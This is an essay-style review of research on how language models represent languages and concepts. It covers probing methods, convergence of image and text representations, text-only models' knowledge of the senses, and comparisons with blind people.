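In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same internal states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. One was the ordinary logit lens. Another was the tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's state to better predict the last layer's state. A third method learns where the states for texts in each language tend to lie at each layer, then estimates which language's region a new state belongs to, without using output words.

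The methods gave systematically different results. The ordinary logit lens detected much more English than the other two, which tended to favour the languages of the task. The tuned lens has its own bias, since it is trained to predict the final answer and may hide an intermediate English stage. The region-based method showed languages mixing in earlier layers. In the two models where the researchers could study this, its agreement with the logit lens stayed low throughout training.

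Despite this disagreement, the influence of English is unlikely to be purely an artefact of the method, because it was weaker in more multilingual models. When the task was to translate between two other languages, English words competed strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya 23 and even less in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. But no one can observe a model's internal language directly, and Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method is right.

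Methods for identifying which language a state is in have a further problem. They assign each state to one or more languages from a fixed list, with no option for "none of these". A state that belonged to no language would at best appear as an even mixture of the listed languages, and at worst be assigned to the nearest one.

Interventions could get around this problem by using distinctions that English lacks. German distinguishes "wissen", to know a fact, from "kennen", to be acquainted with someone or something, and French distinguishes "savoir" from "connaître". English uses "know" for both. Researchers could copy the state for "kennen" into a prompt that asks for a French translation, with no surrounding sentence to reveal the meaning. If the model reliably answered "connaître", the state must have preserved a distinction that "know" does not express. If its choice of French verb did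 not depend on the German one, that would suggest that the concept had passed through something like the English word.

### What stays specific to a language

Even in models whose middle layers are shared across languages, many features belong to one language. Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the late layers that are active on half to nearly all of the tokens in their language. When they removed these features for one language and added those for another, words in the new language became much more likely, though a fully correct answer usually took further adjustments. The circuits for determiners, words such as "the" and "a", were also largely language-specific, which is understandable because Chinese has no articles and German articles depend on gender and case.

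Some links between words also exist in only one language. In one of the models, Arabic features connected "qalb", the word for "heart", with an older sense of change or transformation. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recovered a deep historical relation. A simpler explanation is that the connection comes from spelling, like CLIP's neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. Arabic words for turning and overturning share the consonants q, l and b, and the model often received Arabic words in small fragments.

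Models can also complete a sentence correctly in English but fail on its translation. If a model attached facts to a language-neutral concept, it should be able to use them in every language it can read. The failure could mean that the model stored the fact with the English words, which would count against a shared concept. But it could also mean that the model failed to recognise the concept in the other language, or that it retrieved the right answer but could not express it.

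Harrasse and colleagues found evidence for the last two explanations. They trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. Most of the large changes were in the late layers, where the model turns shared content into words. Arabic also caused difficulty in the first few layers, which had to reassemble words from fragments. Activating groups of the changed features helped the model answer correctly in some examples. But these were small models completing simple sentences, such as one about the four seasons. A larger model may well have learned some obscure facts only in connection with their English wording.

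Researchers could separate the explanations by copying states from a successful English run into the failed Arabic one. If copying the state for the subject of the sentence produced the right Arabic answer, the model had failed to recognise the subject. If only a later state that already contained the answer worked, the model had failed to retrieve the fact. If even that state did not produce the Arabic word, the model had failed to express the answer in Arabic.

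### Independent of language, but still text

The swaps between English and Chinese rule out one version of the grounded view, based on Barsalou's idea that people can think with words. If Claude 3.5 Haiku represented smallness only through the word "small" or "petit", features from an English prompt should not have worked in Chinese, where the word has different tokens. They did work, so they represent something the words have in common.

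Words in different languages could share a feature because they play similar roles in text. "Small" and "petit" both describe mice and villages, and both contrast with words for large things. A model that learned these patterns could represent the two words alike even if it had never processed a picture. The statistical reading can therefore explain features shared across languages as easily as the amodal reading can. Researchers have even used such patterns to match word vectors from separately trained models.

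Adding more languages would not remove this limitation if the model received them all as text. Lindsey and colleagues took the features for heat in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the English word "hot". A swap across formats would have to take the features from a photograph of a fire and still make the model complete the French sentence with "froid".

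## Whether separately trained models converge on one representation

CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and a multilingual language model can use its capacity more efficiently by reusing the same parts for every language. In both cases, the shared representations could be a product of one system's training. Two networks trained separately, one only on pictures and the other only on text, provide a different kind of evidence. They share no weights, and neither was rewarded for matching the other, so any similarity between them must come from their data or from something such networks have in common.

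Huh and colleagues use a mutual-information argument to explain why separately trained networks would converge in an idealised world, but we can only find out how far real networks converge by measuring them.

Of the image encoders that Huh and colleagues tested, DINOv2 and MAE are the best test cases because they learned from pictures without captions or labels. Some encoders are versions of CLIP, which learned from captions. Others learned to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen and named, so some of the structure of language may have reached them through the labels.

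### Counting shared neighbours

The vectors of two separately trained networks are not directly comparable, because a given position in one has no connection with the same position in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare neighbours. They give a set of pictures to one network and the pictures' captions to the other, then check whether both networks place the same items close together. The captions show which items correspond, but neither network trains on the pairs.

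Suppose the image network places a photograph of a spider closest to photographs of a scorpion and a crab, while the language model places the spider's caption closest to the captions for the scorpion and a cobweb. They agree on one of two neighbours, so the spider scores 0.5. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

Here k is the number of neighbours counted for each item. The score does not depend on the neighbours' order or distance.

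Two unrelated networks would still share some neighbours by chance. With 1,024 items, each item has 1,023 possible neighbours. If k = 10, each of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the language model has a probability of 10/1,023 of also being among its ten nearest in the image network. The expected score is therefore 0.0098, which corresponds to roughly one shared neighbour for every ten items.

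Huh and colleagues compared language models from three families with image encoders of various sizes, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and setting k to 10. Since nobody knows in advance which layers should match, they compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image encoders, in a roughly linear relationship. Better image encoders also agreed more with language models. CLIP agreed with them more than encoders trained without language supervision did, but its agreement fell after it was fine-tuned to classify images, as one would expect if captions had produced the extra agreement.

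The highest score, however, was only 0.16. That is about sixteen times the chance level, but the two networks still disagreed on more than eight of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

Huh and colleagues report that a stricter measure, which compares the similarities between all items, showed only a very weak trend, even for networks of the same modality. They counted neighbours instead because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also averaged the language model's states over the whole caption, because the state at the last token gave no strong signal. These choices are defensible, but they made them after seeing that the alternatives gave weaker results.

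Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to become more alike as the networks improve. Fewer representations work well as the number of tasks grows, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend toward simple solutions. But Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the convergence may come from researchers' choices, since many researchers want systems that reason like humans and design those systems for the same hardware.

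### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange their vectors in the same way, it should be possible to match the vectors without knowing any pairs in advance, much as one could align two unlabelled maps of the same coast by shape.

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) did this with word vectors, lists of numbers that simple models assign to words based on the words around them. The researchers had separate vectors for each language and no dictionary. They trained a second network to distinguish vectors mapped from one language to the other from real vectors in the target language, and trained the linear map to make that network fail. They then used the map's best matches as a makeshift dictionary and computed a more accurate map from them. The method translated up to 83.3 per cent of test words correctly between Spanish and English, about as many as methods that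 start with a real dictionary. It also worked for English and Esperanto.

*Robust Cross-lingual Embeddings from Parallel Sentences* (2019) points out that such methods assume that the two sets of vectors have the same structure. This strong assumption is likely to hold less well for languages whose grammar differs more, or when the texts in each language cover different subjects. Success with Spanish and English therefore doesn't show that all languages produce vectors with the same structure.

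Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea from words to whole passages. They worked with text encoders, networks that turn a passage into a single vector, which search engines use to find related documents. Their translator, vec2vec, converts the vectors of two encoders into a common space and back. Its training has several aims:

- a competing network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones;
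- a vector translated to the other encoder's space and back should end up where it started;
- passages should keep the same similarities to one another after translation.

None of these requires knowing which vectors encode the same passage. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on one encoder's embeddings of a million passages and the other encoder's embeddings of a million different passages.

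They then translated the vectors of 65,536 new passages, in batches of 8,192, and checked whether each translated vector was closest, within its batch, to the other encoder's vector for the same passage. Several encoders were based on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs are not very informative. For encoders with different origins, vectors almost never matched before translation. After translation, the right passage was closest in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair.

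These results came from questions and Wikipedia passages like those in the training set. On medical records, the share of correct matches was 60 per cent for one pair of encoders and 1 per cent for another. Even 1 per cent is well above chance, but a universal structure should not depend so heavily on the subject. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best attempt.

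This is the strongest evidence that separately trained networks can share a detailed structure. In the four-event world, eight different ways of matching the rows to events fitted equally well, but with enough varied data, structure alone seems nearly sufficient to match one network's states with another's. Newman's objection remains, because this matching still doesn't show what either network's states stand for.

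The result concerns only text, however. Jha and colleagues call their claim the strong Platonic representation hypothesis, but they limit it to networks with the same modality and training objective. According to Koepke and colleagues, researchers have matched pictures with words without paired examples, but only in restricted settings, such as collections of pictures from 100 categories. There is good evidence that text encoders converge, but the evidence on whether networks of different modalities do comes mainly from studies that count shared neighbours.

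### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues found two ways in which larger networks can appear more similar without being so. One comes from width, the number of values in each vector. Some measures compare two networks' full kernels, which contain the similarities between all pairs of items. If each item has thousands of values and there are only about a thousand items, many patterns will match by chance, so wider networks score higher on these measures even if their vectors are random. Counting shared neighbours largely avoids this problem, because its chance level depends on the number of items and the number of neighbours counted for each (k).

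The other confound is network depth. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting only the best score favors deeper networks. They have more layers to compare, so their best score is higher by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. They then repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If t is a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and s is the real score, the calibrated score is

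(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.40 looks impressive, but if t is 0.35, the calibrated score is only 0.08. A score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 is much less affected, falling to 0.14. (These thresholds are made up.)

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image encoders and language models, using the same 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image encoders fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under the standard measure that compares whole kernels, but stayed near 0.85 under the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that networks of different modalities converge on which items are near one another, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours.

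They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two networks with identical kernels would agree on every item's neighbours, but they could also agree on neighbours without having identical kernels. The correction removes most of the evidence for the stronger claim, that the kernels converge, but doesn't show that it is false. A correlation of 0.45 leaves room for some convergence in the overall arrangement.

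### Which items are related, and how closely

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputes Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. They compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so the difference in results could be due to the use of distances rather than to whether the measures are local or global.

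To separate the two, the researchers built a global measure that ignores distances. They connected each network's 1,024 items into the tree with the smallest total link length, which has 1,023 links, and counted the links that each pair of networks had in common. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected. Better networks generally shared more links, just as they had shared more neighbours.

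This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it sounds. Such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. Two networks that agreed on nearest neighbours would therefore share much of the tree even if they arranged everything else differently. This may partly explain the new score's 0.97 correlation with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The researchers note that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

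Their results on distance are more informative. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the two networks agreed on its length:

weight = exp(−|ln(length in one network ÷ length in the other)| / τ)

The lengths are first rescaled to make the networks comparable. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table's second column gives the weight for lengths that differ by 10 per cent, and the last two show how much of the original calibrated score remained.

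| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10 per cent | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall as the test became stricter. By a rough calculation, the scores in the table are what one would expect if the shared lengths typically differed by about 15 per cent, which may seem small. But the tendency for better networks to agree more also weakened as the test became stricter, at both scales. So more capable networks agree more about which items are related, but there is much less evidence that they agree more about how closely those items are related.

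This result modifies the Aristotelian hypothesis but does not restore the Platonic one, because the Platonic argument from mutual information concerns the kernels' numerical values, which show the weakest convergence.

### A thousand items or fifteen million

All these comparisons of pictures and captions used the same 1,024 items. In a collection this small, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a red sports car may be the only other vehicle. An image network and a language model will both match the car to that vehicle, though perhaps for different reasons. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the image network might be another car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. The two models would then disagree, even though both matches are reasonable.

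Koepke and colleagues tested whether two networks still agree on an item's nearest neighbours when those neighbours are drawn from a larger collection. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, with k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, which is below one in a million for a collection of that size, but it means the two networks agreed on fewer than one in every hundred neighbours.

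Scores for pairs of networks with the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone does not explain the fall. One of these comparisons favors high agreement because it pairs two sizes of the same language model. But DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder also remained aligned, even though they were trained in quite different ways.

The score for pictures and text remained stable as the collection grew when k, the number of neighbours compared for each item, was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. For 15 million items, k is 150,000. Two networks can agree well by this standard if both place cars near cars and spiders near spiders.

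The "local" agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues was measured over ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1 per cent, so it is agreement about fairly broad groups. The same qualification applies to the tree links, which came from the same items. With a million items, better language models agreed more with image encoders when the comparison covered the nearest 1 per cent of items, but not when it covered only the nearest 10 items.

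Koepke and colleagues also used the original 1,024 items to check whether the trend continued in newer language models. The trend did not continue when they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than their average did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, though newer models are approaching the maximum score on these. Agreement levelled off for all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues did not test whether it would rise again if image encoders improved along with language models.

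Short captions might also explain the lack of fine agreement, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, which Google's Gemini wrote for pictures from 1,000 categories. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. The correlation between image networks and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of the highest correlation found between two image networks.

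Most of the agreement between image and language networks came from a few broad patterns. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns of variation in each network, the rankings of image and language networks correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.55 when they kept all the patterns. Networks with the same modality agreed about equally well in both cases, so the remaining patterns are not noise. Each modality seems to arrange details in a consistent way that the other does not share.

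One result fits less well with a simple contrast between coarse and fine structure. When the ranking included only pictures of the same category, agreement between image networks and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between two image networks. The two kinds of network therefore share some fine structure when the captions are rich. Gemini's captions may have raised the agreement, because a model trained on pictures had already selected the details they mention.

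### Pictures that image networks agree on

An average over many items can hide large differences between them. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) measured agreement for each picture separately. They rotated the vectors from four image networks to match one another as closely as possible, then averaged the four vectors for each picture. A picture has low dispersion if all four of its vectors are close to their average.

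Image networks and language models also agreed more on pictures with low dispersion, as measured by a variant of the neighbour score. For DINOv2, agreement was up to twice as high on these pictures as on those with high dispersion. Removing the quarter of pictures on which the image networks disagreed most increased agreement with all 12 language models tested, while removing the quarter on which they agreed most reduced it.

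Two of the four image networks were versions of CLIP, which is trained on images paired with captions, so captions influenced the average used to identify low-dispersion pictures. Hosseini and colleagues also left out one network at a time and used the other three to predict which pictures it would place far from the average. The correlations were positive but modest for all four networks, from 0.21 to 0.43.

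It is unclear what the low-dispersion pictures have in common. They may show a single obvious subject that a caption can easily name, such as a spider on a plain background. If so, the result would fit well with agreement about broad categories. Hosseini and colleagues leave this question to future work, and they used the same 1,024 items, so the doubled scores may still reflect coarse agreement. But the result shows that we can infer little from a single score for two networks about how similarly they represent a particular thing.

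### Which reading predicts coarse agreement

The statistical reading predicts coarse agreement most directly, because it implies that representations agree only on information that pictures and text share. Both usually show whether something is a car, but few captions mention the angle from which the photo was taken.

The limited benefit of longer captions is harder to explain this way. If the two networks differed only because captions omit information, adding it should have kept helping. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks organise the same information differently. A deflationist can reply that a language model learned from its training text which details matter, and that a long caption at test time does not change this. This reply is plausible, but it departs from the mutual-information argument, in which the same things occur together equally often in both modalities.

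The grounded reading also predicts differences in detail, because it holds that representations keep characteristics of the channel that produced them. An image network that groups cars by the angle of the photograph seems to fit this prediction. The coarse agreement is less expected, since a language model has no perception of its own. A grounded theorist could explain it by saying that text carries traces of what its writers saw.

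Researchers could test these explanations by training a language model on text that describes angle, lighting and position as consistently as photographs show them. If the model then grouped cars as an image network does, the statistics of ordinary text would explain the difference. If it did not, the input format or network design would be a more likely cause.

The amodal reading is consistent with the results but does not predict them. Two networks with symbols for the same categories might agree on what belongs in each category but attach different perceptual details to it. If the symbols were arbitrary, though, nothing would require the networks to place the symbol for spiders near the one for scorpions.

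Some philosophers also doubt that there is one representation on which networks could converge. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks arrange things similarly across modalities, but argues that the Platonic hypothesis is unmotivated because networks can only converge on another representation, and the underlying events in Huh and colleagues' idealised world are not representations. This objection seems somewhat too strict, because the table of mutual information is a specific candidate for the end point, even if real networks do not reach it.

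*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a more serious difficulty, the disjunction problem. If two networks both place crabs in poor light among the spiders, they could have a perfect neighbour score, but the score would not show whether they had mistaken crabs for spiders or had a broader category that includes both. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

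## What models trained on text alone learn about the senses

A language model that has never processed a picture still groups cars with cars and spiders with spiders, much as an image network does. Comparing these groupings doesn't show how much the model knows about the things in them, so researchers have asked language models thousands of questions about how things look, sound, taste and feel, and compared the answers with people's.

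A text-only model might acquire concepts in full if they are amodal symbols, because their format doesn't require a sense organ. If concepts instead reuse states of perception and action, the model should lack part of every concrete concept, and it should lack the most where people rely most on seeing, tasting or handling things.

These predictions are about the format of concepts, but most of the experiments measure knowledge. A text-only model might not know that all of a spider's legs grow from the front part of its body. One sentence would teach it this fact, and its concept might have the same format as a biologist's both before and after. Another model might describe spiders perfectly from what it had read, but have no state like those caused by seeing a spider. Missing knowledge is therefore evidence about format only if no description could supply it.

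A text-only model's success is also limited evidence about how people think. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that sensorimotor simulation might contribute to knowledge without being necessary for it. A text-only model that knew everything people know about spiders would show that such knowledge is possible without simulation, but people might still use simulation to think about spiders.

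### Rating 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The human ratings came from two published collections. For one, 829 people rated words on dimensions not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. For the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body) and through the actions of five parts of the body.

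When asked about the senses and movement, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers then asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing, which is a question about people that someone could answer well without having had the experience.

Xu and colleagues measured how well individual people agreed with one another and used this as the standard for the models. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less well than people agreed with one another.

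| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the models met the standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor dimensions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. The two text-only models did not meet it for any sense or any kind of movement. The standard is fairly lenient because individual ratings vary a good deal. A model that tracks the average can agree with people better than they agree with one another, as GPT-4 did on sight and touch.

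Xu and colleagues also compared how models and people arrange the words by similarity. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is closer to noodles when taste and appearance are included. For OpenAI's two models, the correlation with people's arrangements was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's two models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, and by about the same amount. The gradual decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor dimensions therefore appears only in OpenAI's models.

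The weak results for movement could mean that texts seldom mention which body parts an action involves, or that people learn such things mainly by moving. Only the second explanation favours the grounded view. The test may also have disadvantaged the models, because people saw a picture of the five body parts while the models received a description.

### What text records about colour, taste and touch

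Researchers knew before chatbots became common that text preserves some of the structure of perception. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, studied colour words in BERT and two similar text-only models. The researchers used data from an earlier study in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They placed each colour word at the average position of the samples given that name, in the kind of colour space that Huh and colleagues used. They then calculated how similar each pair of the 18 most common colour words was in this space and in each model, and correlated the two sets of similarities.

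The correlation for BERT was weak, at most 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender and pink in both colour space and BERT, but the order of colours within such clusters did not match consistently.

Simple counts of which words occur within three words of a colour term reached 0.17. The counts came even closer to BERT when Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the colour samples from the words. After they subtracted what the map achieved with shuffled colours, it explained 76 per cent of the variation with BERT and 71 per cent with the counts. Much of what BERT had learned about colour was therefore already present in how words co-occur, as the statistical reading predicts.

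Later models can answer questions about the senses directly. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models to rate 3,611 words on the same six senses. The table shows how closely three of the models agreed with people's average ratings. The last column shows how closely the average ratings of two groups of ten people agreed with each other.

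| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 rated words for smell and taste about as well as people did, though it has never received either as input. Its ratings must have come from text, perhaps supplemented by pictures, so a model can give human-like ratings for a sense it lacks. GPT-4o tended to associate words with more senses than people did. For "teatime", it rated touch 2.9 out of 5 and smell 3.8, while people rated them about 1.3 and 1.8.

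The published human ratings may also have been in the models' training data. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other sets of ratings and found similar agreement for most dimensions, but those ratings were public too. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoids the problem by predicting people's ratings from simple word vectors instead of prompting a large model, which also rules out any influence from pictures.

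### Recognising a dimension without drawing on it

A model might rate words correctly on a dimension when asked about it but not use that dimension otherwise. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested this with abstract nouns such as "justice" on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than those in the earlier rating studies.

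The researchers asked each model to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor, internal states and emotions, social, and verbal associations. The researchers then calculated the share of each noun's answers in each category and correlated the models' shares with people's. No model exceeded an average correlation of 0.37, whereas the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the correlation was 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

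The models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. Overall, they used sensorimotor properties about as often as people did, but frequently for different words. Larger models did not reliably do better. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The result was very different when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better.

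They also looked for these dimensions inside two versions of Gemma 3, using sparse autoencoders. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose strength correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even though they measured it just before the model listed properties rather than while it rated words. Gemma therefore seems to have some of this information when it lists properties, but not to use it as people do. The correlations may be somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best match from many features.

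Steering the features had the expected effects. Amplifying the social feature in the smaller model raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, and amplifying the sensory feature raised the share of sensorimotor properties by 5.3 points. But some features also responded to words outside their dimension. Chlapanis and colleagues treat these results as exploratory and consider steering only a check, because it overrides the model's normal processing.

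The gap in free listing may reflect a chatbot's style more than its concepts. A model that has learned to give helpful explanations may list what an encyclopedia would mention about justice, while a person lists whatever comes to mind, such as anger at an unfair decision. The experiments don't separate style from concepts. They also provide little evidence about the effects of lacking sight, since many of the newer models accept pictures and the biggest shortfall was in emotions and internal states.

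### People who have never seen

Like models trained on text alone, people blind from birth learn about the visible world without seeing it, but their concepts are certainly human. They talk about that world much as sighted people do, although Aristotle thought that people can't think without mental images (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021, *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*). *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults judge the similarity in meaning of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. *Consensus Paper* reports that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about the causes and effects of colours.

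Blind people's knowledge of visual properties does have gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Language models show a similar gap between rating properties and listing them freely. The sorting result also suggests that sight affects which properties people treat as important, as well as which ones they know.

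Blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. This is plausibly because people have more reason to talk about the colour of a stop sign than that of a particular cup.

Studies show that the brain can support similar knowledge in different ways. Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau (2026), in *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, describe research in which blind and sighted people answered questions about visual properties equally quickly, but the sighted used visual brain regions more. In another study, colour words activated some of the same regions in both groups and additional ones only in the sighted.

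Grounded theorists would expect the extra activity if sighted people re-enact colours. An amodalist can call it a by-product of the kind Mahon and Caramazza describe, and locate the concept in the shared regions. Activity in the visual cortex is also hard to interpret because, in people born blind, that area often responds to language. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* links the visual cortex's representation of object colours to its connection with the language system, even in sighted people.

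Blind people don't seem to treat visible things simply as abstractions. The words "rainbow", "freedom" and "rain" produce three distinct patterns of brain activity in them, although they can't perceive a rainbow any more than they can perceive freedom. This is hard to reconcile with a simple division, like Dove's, between concrete and abstract concepts.

Toro-Hernández and colleagues also analysed recordings in which 22 blind and 26 sighted Italians described the meanings of words. An earlier analysis had found that the blind speakers mentioned fewer perceptual properties and more associated objects and events. The new analysis measured how unpredictably each speaker moved from one property to the next. Sighted speakers moved less predictably when describing emotions than when describing fruits, vegetables and animals, but blind speakers showed no such overall difference between abstract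 and concrete words. The researchers conclude that the results challenge strong versions of grounded cognition as well as strictly amodal views.

However, the measure is questionable. A step counts as large if it is at least as long as the median step in the same description, so about half the steps are always large. The score therefore depends mostly on the number of steps and reveals little about how predictable they were. Even if a better measure found such a difference, it would not be evidence against amodal concepts, because experience could affect how people organise knowledge without determining its format.

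Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a text-only model because they still have their other senses. Studies of them therefore provide good evidence that most concepts do not require sight, but not that those concepts require no perception. The model, on the other hand, receives far more language than a person does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

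### What pictures add

If sight shapes concepts, training a language model on pictures should do more than teach it extra facts. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on pictures as well as text, with their text-only counterparts, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. They measured how strongly people's ratings on each dimension were related to their ratings for sight. Ease of imagining, for example, was closely related to sight, while taste was hardly related. The more closely a dimension was related to sight, the more the models trained on pictures tended to improve on their text-only counterparts. The strength of a dimension's relation to sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's models and 26 per cent between Google's.

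Performance on touch also improved, although neither model can feel anything. Pictures could have taught the models about surfaces and shapes, which would help them answer questions about touch. But GPT-4 is also thought to be about ten times as large as GPT-3.5, and it had the most room to improve where GPT-3.5 was weakest, including on touch. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which makes it less likely that pictures caused most of GPT-4's improvement.

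GPT-4o and GPT-4 are closer in size, as far as outsiders can tell. GPT-4o also accepts sound and video, but Lee and colleagues found that it agreed with people less than GPT-4 did overall, and much less about sight.

Open models allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can test a language model alongside a version that its developers extended to accept pictures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, gave such pairs 1,400 text questions, for example which fruit has the roughest skin. The versions with vision scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average, while increasing one vision model, Qwen2-VL, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised its score by about 13 points. The best model scored 69 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for people.

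Most models did worst on visual questions, particularly those that required rotating a shape or picturing a posture. People might well answer these by simulating the scene, as grounded theorists would predict. But training on pictures hardly helped, so lack of visual training can't be the main reason the models did poorly. The models may have learned to describe pictures without learning to use visual states to answer questions in text.

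Training on pictures may also change how a model represents words more when it happens early. Yang and colleagues tested whether word vectors place words such as "small" closer to "little" than to "big". CLIP, whose text encoder was trained with pictures from the start, did best on visual words, with 75 per cent correct, while the text-only BERT did best overall. In most of the other vision models, developers had added pictures to a language model that was already trained. However, CLIP also differs from the other models in many other ways, which might explain its result.

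### How an amodal theorist can accept these results

An amodal theorist can explain all these results by the information available to each model. Texts and pictures do not match one to one, so much of what people perceive never gets written down, and a text-only model will know less about it. Pictures supply some of the missing facts. Similarly, a blind person may not know whether bears are larger than cows because nobody has told them.

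Fodor and Machery would apply this explanation differently. Fodor holds that beliefs about spiders are not part of the symbol SPIDER, so a person who didn't know what spiders look like could still have the whole concept. Machery equates a concept with default knowledge, so a model whose first associations with justice are verbal would have a different concept of justice from a person whose first association is anger, but both concepts could be amodal.

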